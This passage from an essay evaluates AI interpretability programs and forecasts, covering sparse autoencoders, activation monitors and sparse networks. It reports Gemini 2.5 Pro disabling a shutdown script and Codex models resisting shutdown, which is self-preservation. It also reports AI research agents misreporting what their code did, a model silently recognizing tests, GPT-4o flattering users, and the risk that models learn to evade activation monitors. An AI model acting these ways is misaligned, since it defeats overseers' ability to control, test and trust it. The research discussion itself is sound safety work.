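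The team concluded that SAEs did not justify the amount of work going into them, but not that they are useless. In one project it had supervised, researchers studying why models make things up found, without looking for them, SAE features that seemed to track whether a model knew anything about a named person or thing. Strengthening or weakening these features made models invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

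The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task on an existing model as a stand-in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. If a line of work shows no promise after about two weeks, the team aims to drop it.

Their investigation of shutdown resistance shows how far this can lead from studying a network's internals, because it produced a useful answer without examining any activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models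 still occasionally resisted.

The team's main example, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also only partly supports its advice. By Nanda and colleagues' own account, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started without a measurable task, wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. The example is therefore good evidence for testing conclusions on a real task, but not for choosing that task in advance.

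### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic made a similar change. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also now describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction, instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

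Nanda and colleagues emphasized disappointment, but Lindsey starts with what Anthropic needs interpretability to do, which is to explain misbehavior that has already happened, catch more of it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable for these purposes, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra.

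Anthropic seems to have shifted away from full reverse engineering both because the project was failing and because more urgent work came up. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. He reports more success in translating activations into text. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on this work, though the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The shift is therefore weaker evidence against full reverse engineering than Google DeepMind's change, but it shows that the company most closely associated with that goal no longer puts it first.

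### How much the leaders' verdicts are worth

People who have led a program know things about it that outsiders don't, such as which experiments they never published, but they also have an interest in how it is judged. DARPA's managers had reason to present the money as well spent, which makes their less flattering findings more believable. Nanda's team had worked on SAEs for much of a year, so it had little to gain from admitting that this was partly a mistake.

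The Google DeepMind team has an interest in promoting its new approach, which it invites other researchers to take up. It says the approach has "already shown itself to be more promising", but supports this with selected examples, not a count of what each approach produced for the effort. The team anticipated the suspicion that it was trying to prove its worth to Google, and replied that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies, including Jacob Steinhardt and Stephen Casper, had argued for much the same approach. That partly answers the suspicion, since those outsiders had no need to please Google.

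The two companies' reviews aren't fully independent either. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's review, and his team's work was the review's leading example. The agreement between the two reviews should therefore count as somewhat weaker evidence than two separate conclusions would.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious work might succeed with time. They answered "Maybe?" when asked whether they were giving up, and said that in a strictly technical sense they were. They disagree among themselves about how much effort to put into basic science.

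One reader argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted the effects of their theories, least of all before inventing them, and who might have worked on something else under a rule that work must prove useful within ten years. This is a fair warning about research in general, but it doesn't help anyone choose between ambitious projects, because people could have made the same argument for the many that led nowhere.

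The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that, under the new rules, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Methods that examine a model's internals require a lot of resources, and they now compete on the same tasks as methods that ignore the internals. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be false and can't be traced to particular parts of an activation.

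In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for wanting deep understanding of models. The first is that developers look for deception mostly by talking to a model, which he compared to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers are somewhat informative, but the method is weakest when the model is deceptive. The second is that people who could see inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas today they have to find each one by trial. These arguments don't make deep understanding more achievable, but they explain why researchers keep returning to it, since partial tools would not give the same assurance.

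Cammarata argues that the goal is achievable. He calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and reports similar neurons in language models with trillions of parameters. By contrast, Nanda's team suspected in 2025 that networks combine some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behavior, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Cammarata and Nanda's team could both be right about neurons and still disagree about how much of a model's behavior depends on the messy part.

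### Ten predictions about one paper

All of these verdicts came after the results. In May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and a critic of how the field tests its methods, published probabilities in advance for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists all ten.

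Casper's predictions can be scored with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score means the forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

| What the paper would contain | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and find it coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
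| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| A model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behavior present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
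| They find and fix a fault absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| An SAE's reconstruction error reveals unusual inputs | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Edits that researchers did not choose for being easy | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score is about 0.022. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

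The score is excellent, but some of the questions were easy. Casper noted that the first three outcomes had all happened in earlier papers, so he expected them again. Scoring the third also required judgment. If an example of a "useful type of task" had to be more useful than the ones in the paper, the third outcome would count as a miss and the Brier score would rise to 0.082, which is still good.

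Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, and three occurred. This shortfall is too small to support his view that the paper underperformed. If the outcomes were independent, the total would typically vary by about one either way, so a gap of 0.74 is well within chance. For the last seven items alone, he expected one success and got none, which would happen about a third of the time even if his probabilities were right.

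The list is more informative for its distinction between demonstrations, which he expected, and evidence that SAEs could do something practical better than other methods, which he doubted the paper would provide. He was right about the paper, and comparisons with simpler methods in 2025 mostly found no practical advantage for SAEs either. But he was predicting only what one team would put in one paper, and he would have been right whether a missing experiment had failed or had never been tried. He has also acknowledged being wrong about the field before, so this success doesn't represent his whole record.

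### Betting on the remaining seven

The market was on whether researchers across the field, given another year, would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had already achieved three, so they needed five of the other seven.

In April 2025, with about a month left, the price implied a 16% chance, which was generous. If the seven were equally likely and independent, each would have needed about a 45% chance to give 16% overall. Casper had given none of them more than a 25% chance for the original paper. A year of work by many teams should raise those chances, but four of the seven had started at 15% or less.

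The market resolved NO on June 2, so the April price had a squared error of about 0.026. Nobody seems to have checked the literature thoroughly. The market's creator presumed that the answer was no and gave people little time to argue otherwise. People bet on Manifold with play money, and this market was small, so its price is only a rough guide to what informed people believed. The market would also have resolved NO whether researchers had achieved four of the seven or none, so the outcome doesn't show how many they achieved.

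### Amodei's goal for 2027

The most prominent unresolved forecast is in Amodei's April 2025 essay. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He chose that date because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he thought it basically unacceptable to know so little about how they work.

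The essay doesn't define the terms, but it describes Anthropic's ultimate goal as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. A fair test would use faults that arose in ordinary training and that developers later confirmed by other means, and it would give the tool no hints about what to look for. If a model had 20 such faults, a tool that found 11 would have detected most of them, but few people would call it reliable if it also raised 200 false alarms.

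By that standard, interpretability had not reached the goal by early December 2026. The best evidence in its favor comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. They detected something new there, rather than explaining a problem that people had already noticed, as they did in the language-switching case.

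The evidence against the forecast is stronger. Without the training data, agents with the same tool won the auditing game at most 15% of the time, and tools that work on activations had mixed results on the 56 models with planted behaviors. Lindsey's team does not yet trust its own monitors as a main defense. No published test has measured what share of a model's naturally occurring problems interpretability can find, so nobody knows how far that share is from "most".

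The deadline is ambiguous too. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, less than four weeks remain, and meeting the goal would take a sudden change. If it means before 2027 ends, almost thirteen months remain, and the tools have improved quickly since the essay appeared.

Amodei also made a more cautious prediction, saying he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). This outcome is close to the 2027 goal, which suggests that 2027 was his target and that he expected success in the later period. Missing the goal would therefore be weak evidence about his judgment as a forecaster, though it would still matter to anyone who had planned around it.

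### Promises without dates

Few of the field's earlier promises can be scored this way, because a score needs a deadline, a test of success and a probability.

| Statement | Deadline | Test of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017: pictures and other tools will help people understand networks | None | None | None |
| DARPA, 2016: explanations will help users trust AI appropriately | End of a four-year program | Better performance than with a basic interface | None |
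| Casper, 2024: contents of one paper | The paper's release | Ten described experiments | 5% to 99% |
| Amodei, 2025: detecting most problems | "By 2027" | Undefined | None |
| Amodei, 2025: reliable diagnosis | 5 to 10 years | Undefined | "Bet strongly" |

A promise with no deadline can't be shown to have failed, because its supporters can always say that it needs more time. If nobody specified a test, both sides can claim to have been right. Leaving out the probability is a less obvious problem. If ten researchers each describe a payoff they consider 20% likely, they should expect about two successes, but a reader who took all ten as promises will count about eight failures. Many of the founding papers used words like "perhaps" and "potentially", and nobody can now say whether those meant 5% or 50%.

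Pessimists were no more precise than optimists. A longtime skeptic responded to Google DeepMind's announcement by calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and pointing out that he had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems years earlier. He deserves some credit because he had also published detailed criticisms. But leaving a topic off a list isn't a forecast of what will fail or when, and the omission would have looked equally wise if interpretability had made slow but useful progress.

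AI companies can write better goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one that the company set in February 2026. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic would have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, could find together. It would also write a report comparing the two. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

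Anthropic judged its own success, so an outside check would be useful. It had also expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal. Counting the goal as met, the forecast's squared error is 0.16 if that phrase meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

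## What predicted failure, and how to forecast current programs

We can't score undated promises as forecasts, so the table below compares them with what happened for the four programs and the five kinds of payoff. "Partly delivered" means a benefit arrived but was narrower or less reliable than promised. "Not delivered" includes promises that nobody tested properly. The circuits row includes the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that grew out of that program.

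| Program | Justified trust | Finding errors | New knowledge | Assurance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Not delivered: no tests with readers | Never promised | Partly delivered: evidence against some of biologists' rules | Never promised | Never promised |
| Saliency maps | Disputed: DARPA found gains on hard tasks, others found little | Partly delivered: engineers debug with attributions, but maps missed unknown planted faults | Never promised | Never promised | Not delivered: no good evidence that users could correct systems |
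| Neuron visualization | Never promised | Never promised | Never promised | Never promised | Never promised |
| Circuits | Never promised | Partly delivered: supporting evidence in audits | Partly delivered: unexpected vision neurons, a missing protein label | Not delivered: no safety argument rests on it | Never promised |

None of the eight promises that founders and funders made has fully come true. Four came partly true, three did not, and the evidence on one conflicts. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, Towell and Shavlik only implied that rules would make networks easier to rely on, so a stricter reader would mark that cell "never promised".

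The row for neuron visualization isn't a clean record, since its founders promised understanding but didn't name a use for it.

In three of the 12 cells marked "never promised", the program produced a benefit anyway. Automata extracted from networks exposed errors, a method close to attribution helped chemists find a class of antibiotics, and Anthropic used SAE features to change how a model behaved in tests. The best-measured benefit, probes that screen users' requests with little compute, came from outside the four programs.

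### Six warning signs

The counts below are based on each program's founding work, because a warning sign is only useful if people can see it early. No program fully kept its promises, so each one counts as evidence for a sign if it had that sign and against it if it didn't.

| Warning sign | For | Against | Programs without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers judged success by appearance | 2 | 2 | Rule extraction measured fidelity; circuits researchers tested curve detectors in several ways |
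| No control test | 4 | 0 | None |
| No simple baseline | 2 | 2 | Rule extraction had C4.5; DARPA planned to compare with a basic interface |
| No named user or task | 2 | 2 | Rule extraction had DNA tasks; DARPA had analysts and test operators |
| Results only on small or chosen examples | 3 | 1 | Simonyan and colleagues scored object location on a whole test set |
| Explanations grow as fast as the network | 2 | 2 | A saliency map is one image for any network; extracted trees did not follow network size |

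In Craven's experiments, the length of an extracted tree depended more on how many inputs mattered than on the size of the network. The telephone task had his largest networks but produced one of his shortest trees. This supports the last verdict on rule extraction, which may be surprising because lists of rules can become enormous. With neuron visualization and circuits, explanations do grow with the network, because each new neuron needs another picture or description.

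These counts don't help much in ranking whole programs. Circuits had five of the six signs, while rule extraction and saliency maps had two each, yet circuits did no worse on its promises, probably because its founders promised less. A missing control test predicted failure every time, but every program lacked one, so this sign can't separate better programs from worse ones.

Two of the signs, baselines and named tasks, are better for predicting whether anyone will be able to tell if a program has worked than for predicting whether it will work. Rule extraction and DARPA's program had both, so people could see within a few years if the results were disappointing. Neuron visualization had neither, and three years passed between its best-known statement and the first of the experiments comparing its images with photographs.

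The signs do better on single results. Researchers eventually added a missing control test or baseline to at least eight prominent findings, and six of them did no better than the check:

- Guided backpropagation gave much the same maps for random networks.
- Features from random language models got interpretability scores about as good as features from trained ones.
- Synthetic images helped people less than photographs.
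- Several saliency methods ranked pixels worse than chance.
- SAE classifiers lost to linear probes.
- SAE steering lost to prompting.

The two findings that held up were that induction heads play a role in copying and that a small language model encodes where places are. A prediction that each finding would weaken under a proper check would have been right about three times in four, though the figure depends on which findings are selected.

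All of these counts are weak evidence. The four programs are closely related. Chris Olah, for instance, helped lead both neuron visualization and circuits, so those two are hardly independent trials. Hindsight also affects which signs and promises get counted. People tend to list the signs that fit the failures they know about. A reader in 2026 notices a sentence about safety in a 2021 paper because safety has since become the main use people want for interpretability, but the people who wrote it may have given it much less weight.

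### What the critics argued

Some critics named these signs before the most relevant results came in, which partly answers the worry about hindsight. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) started from Stephen Casper's *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts written from the viewpoint of someone who has to fix a faulty system. Casper's main complaint was that researchers judged interpretability tools too leniently. An engineer cares whether a tool solves the problem better than the alternatives, not whether it is elegant or difficult to build.

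Segerie illustrated this with a 2023 paper that found ways to make leading chatbots break their rules without interpreting their internals. He suspected that the AI safety community would have been very excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying a model's internals.

Casper also objected that most circuit research relied on people rather than tools to come up with explanations, and that it studied problems simple enough for a person to solve with a short program. Such work would not scale, because explaining a larger model would require far more human insight. The objection is weaker now that AI agents write descriptions of neurons, although somebody still has to check them.

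Segerie went further and argued that any goal people pursue with interpretability is probably better pursued without it. A company that discovered deception in one of its models would more likely have found it by prompting the model than by looking inside it. Segerie pointed out that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain things they had already noticed, and asked for counterexamples.

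Segerie was most confident in rejecting what Neel Nanda had called *enumerative safety*, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it is good at recognizing dangerous objects. The harm would come from how features work together, so a list of them would be little help in predicting it, just as a list of atoms is little help in predicting whether a molecule is poisonous. This argument applies even if the tools label every neuron perfectly.

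Three years later, the evidence for Segerie's claims is mixed. The 2025 comparisons mostly supported the claim that simpler methods would do better. The language-switching fault in Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the pattern, since people noticed the odd replies before they examined the model's internals. But the same audit found signs that the model detected tests without mentioning this in its output, the sort of counterexample Segerie had asked for.

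Segerie also doubted that people could gain radically new knowledge from a network's weights or activations, but the chess experiment with four grandmasters is evidence that they can. The argument also relied on models reasoning in plain English that people could monitor, which Lindsey expects to become less dependable. Segerie has since conceded that some of the claims are now incorrect and has become more optimistic, mainly because of SAEs, though they now seem to be poor evidence for that optimism.

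Orgad and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but blame incentives more than methods. A new machine learning method usually has to beat others on an established benchmark to be taken seriously, but an interpretability paper can succeed on novelty alone. Reviewers may even dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that found other researchers mostly cite interpretability work for its ideas, rather than for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

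Their remedy is to judge work by how precisely it specifies an action somebody could take and how well it has tested that action. A claim like "This could inform safety research" does badly on both, while an editing method with published code and measured side effects does well. Their checklist for researchers includes a specific problem, a named audience, realistic models and a comparison with ordinary methods such as prompting, so it covers three of the six warning signs. They also concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

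### Payoffs nobody planned

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the demand for practical results with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were producing lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass to build a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

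A reader objected that Galileo was not acting on idle curiosity, since he had been thinking for years about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the essay. This matters for forecasting because Galileo had a clear question and an instrument that had already passed a practical test on distant ships, while several current programs have a clear question but no tested instrument yet.

Linear probes are a better example than Galileo because they come from interpretability itself. Barez and colleagues describe researchers in the late 2010s using probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information about grammar or sentence length. Nobody needed a product that did this. A forecaster applying the "no named user" sign in 2016 would have rated probes less likely to succeed, yet they are now used to screen requests to Gemini and Claude.

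*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written by Chris Potts in 2025, lists other benefits. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations to design a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads influenced several later model designs. These are improvements in performance, though, and Potts admitted to having no success story in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering toward users, people noticed the problem from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery.

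*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also raises the possibility that the research is good practice for related work that matters more, as it seems to have been for the researchers who moved from SAEs to probes.

All this is a good reason to fund a variety of programs, but much less reason to raise the forecast for any one of them, because the benefit may come from a rival program or differ from the one its founders describe.

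### Better models and automated researchers

The second reply is that the past is a poor guide because labor is no longer scarce. Circuit research used to take skilled people months, and AI agents can now run many of the same experiments. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability is likely to make progress relevant to safety, provided computers can check the results. It also argues that there is no reason to expect work with hard-to-specify goals to be automated on the same schedule.

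The difficult part of automating interpretability research is checking the results. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a system that checks whether AI-written research followed its own plan, whether the experiments can be rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Some AI agents reported disabling parts of a model when their code had not done so. The speaker concluded that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is automated too, and that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the evaluators.

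In November 2026, tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that an interpreter does not have to be as capable as the model it studies. The argument relies on the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the claim that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If that is right, a weaker model that people trust could help interpret a stronger one that they don't. It would help least with ideas that only the stronger model has, and those may be the ones that matter most.

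Cheap labor should therefore raise the odds of success most for claims that can be tested automatically, such as whether a description of a neuron predicts its activations, and least for claims that depend on someone's judgment of whether an explanation is satisfying. Agents can also produce many attractive findings without a control test, so the warning signs matter more as research becomes cheaper.

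### A worked forecast

*Reference-class forecasting* means starting from how often similar attempts succeeded and only then considering what is special about the new one. People who start with the details of a project tend to be too optimistic, because they imagine how it could succeed and overlook the many ways similar projects failed.

An example claim about a current program is that, by the end of 2027, researchers will publish a blind test on at least ten models with planted faults, in which auditors who can read text descriptions of activations find significantly more faults than auditors with the best output-only tools. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

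The claim describes a full success at finding errors, and none of the eight earlier promises was a full success. Eight attempts are too few to justify a starting probability of zero, so a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were going to come true than if it were not.

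| Evidence | Multiply odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Text descriptions already beat other interpretability tools in one auditing game | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| On 56 other models, tools that used only outputs did better than tools that used activations | ½ | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Several teams already run such tests, and both tools and auditors are improving quickly | 3 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
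| Only about 13 months remain, while earlier programs had at least four years | ½ | 3 to 9 | 25% |

The result is 25%, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Promises within a program tend to succeed or fail together, so we could count programs instead of promises. Three of the four programs made practical promises, which gives a starting point of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%, and the same adjustments raise it to 43%.

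The multipliers are guesses too. Someone who thinks the single auditing game is weak evidence might use 2 instead of 4, which lowers the first result from 25% to 14%. Writing the steps down lets people who disagree about a forecast see which step they disagree on.

### Networks trained to be sparse

One current program tries to avoid reading tangled networks by training more readable ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose weights are mostly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Reading such a neuron is closer to reading Towell and Shavlik's seven-input example. The general idea is old, since Setiono and Liu also simplified networks before extracting rules from them.

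The researchers tested whether this makes circuits simpler:

1. They trained a sparse model and an ordinary dense one that predicted text about equally well.
2. They chose several simple tasks, which they had designed by hand.
3. For each task, they removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task.
4. They compared the sizes of what was left.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks, which is more than many earlier circuit studies showed.

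Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, reports a larger reduction, measured against the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao reports explaining behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, some 280 times fewer. The sixteenfold figure is fairer because it comes from comparing two models on the same tasks and counting their parts the same way.

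*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that models with sparser weights are more interpretable but less capable. Companies are unlikely to accept a much weaker model just because it is easier to interpret, so the researchers also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones. They trained *bridges*, linear maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. A researcher might then study one behavior of a dense model through the sparse model connected to it.

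OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long path ahead. Gao adds that randomly chosen neurons in a sparse model are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits the researchers isolated. This is the "chosen examples" sign, and it helps that a supporter of the program pointed it out.

### Five current bets

The programs below are ranked from most to least likely to deliver a practical safety benefit in the next few years, based on the warning signs and the results so far.

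| Bet | Warning signs visible now | Would raise the forecast | Would lower the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read activations | Few, though most results come from test data | Low miss rates against attackers who keep adapting | Models learn to misbehave without triggering the monitor |
| Activations translated into text | Fluent output invites judgment by appearance; the tools grow with the model | Descriptions identify the cause of a natural fault before other evidence does | Descriptions report a motive as often in models that lack it |
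| Neuron-level study by AI agents | No control test for "one main job"; labels grow with the model; no named user | Labels predict behavior on unfamiliar prompts | The share of neurons with one job collapses when outsiders set the thresholds |
| Networks trained to be sparse | Small models, hand-made tasks, no named user | A bridge explains a behavior of a deployed model and passes causal scrubbing | The cost in capability stays high as sparse models grow |
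| Full reverse engineering | Chosen circuits, no named user, explanations that grow with the model | A randomly chosen part of a large model passes a strict test | AI agents supply ample labor and strict tests still fail |

Monitors rank first because they have a named task, strong baselines and measured cost savings. The forecast is good for detecting misuse, because developers can collect examples of harmful requests, but weaker for deception, because there are few confirmed examples to train on. One reader of Gao's essay warned that training a model against a monitor's signal may teach the model to hide that signal. The monitor could then catch less while appearing to improve.

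Text descriptions have already helped in real audits, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Researchers could easily design a control test that gives the same verbalizer activations from a model with a hidden motive and from a matched model without one, then counts how often it reports the motive for each. If the rates were nearly equal, such as 15% and 14%, the descriptions would be reflecting the verbalizer's prior rather than what the model represents.

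The case for studying neurons with AI agents improved quickly during 2026. Cammarata promises a companion paper with details on much larger models, such as Kimi K3. But whether 90% or 70% of neurons have one main function matters less for forecasting than whether anyone uses the labels to correctly predict something surprising about a model.

Sparse training is at an earlier stage, so a lack of practical results is weaker evidence against it. The bridges to dense models deserve the most attention, because without them researchers can explain only sparse models, which few people would choose to use.

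Full reverse engineering has the worst prospects over the next few years but the largest potential benefit. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong, instead of adding print statements, which give only a few clues at a time. Gao also expects real understanding to stay useful when models change, or at least to give some warning before a safety method stops working.

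But Gao also writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. One respondent to the essay argued that the goal is impossible in principle, because to be sure of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong, and no person can keep that much detail in mind. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, and hoped instead that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough.

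Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. This milestone is useful for forecasting because it is far short of the final goal and fairly easy to recognize. If AI agents can do most of the work and nobody has reached it by the end of 2028, a shortage of researchers will no longer be a good explanation.
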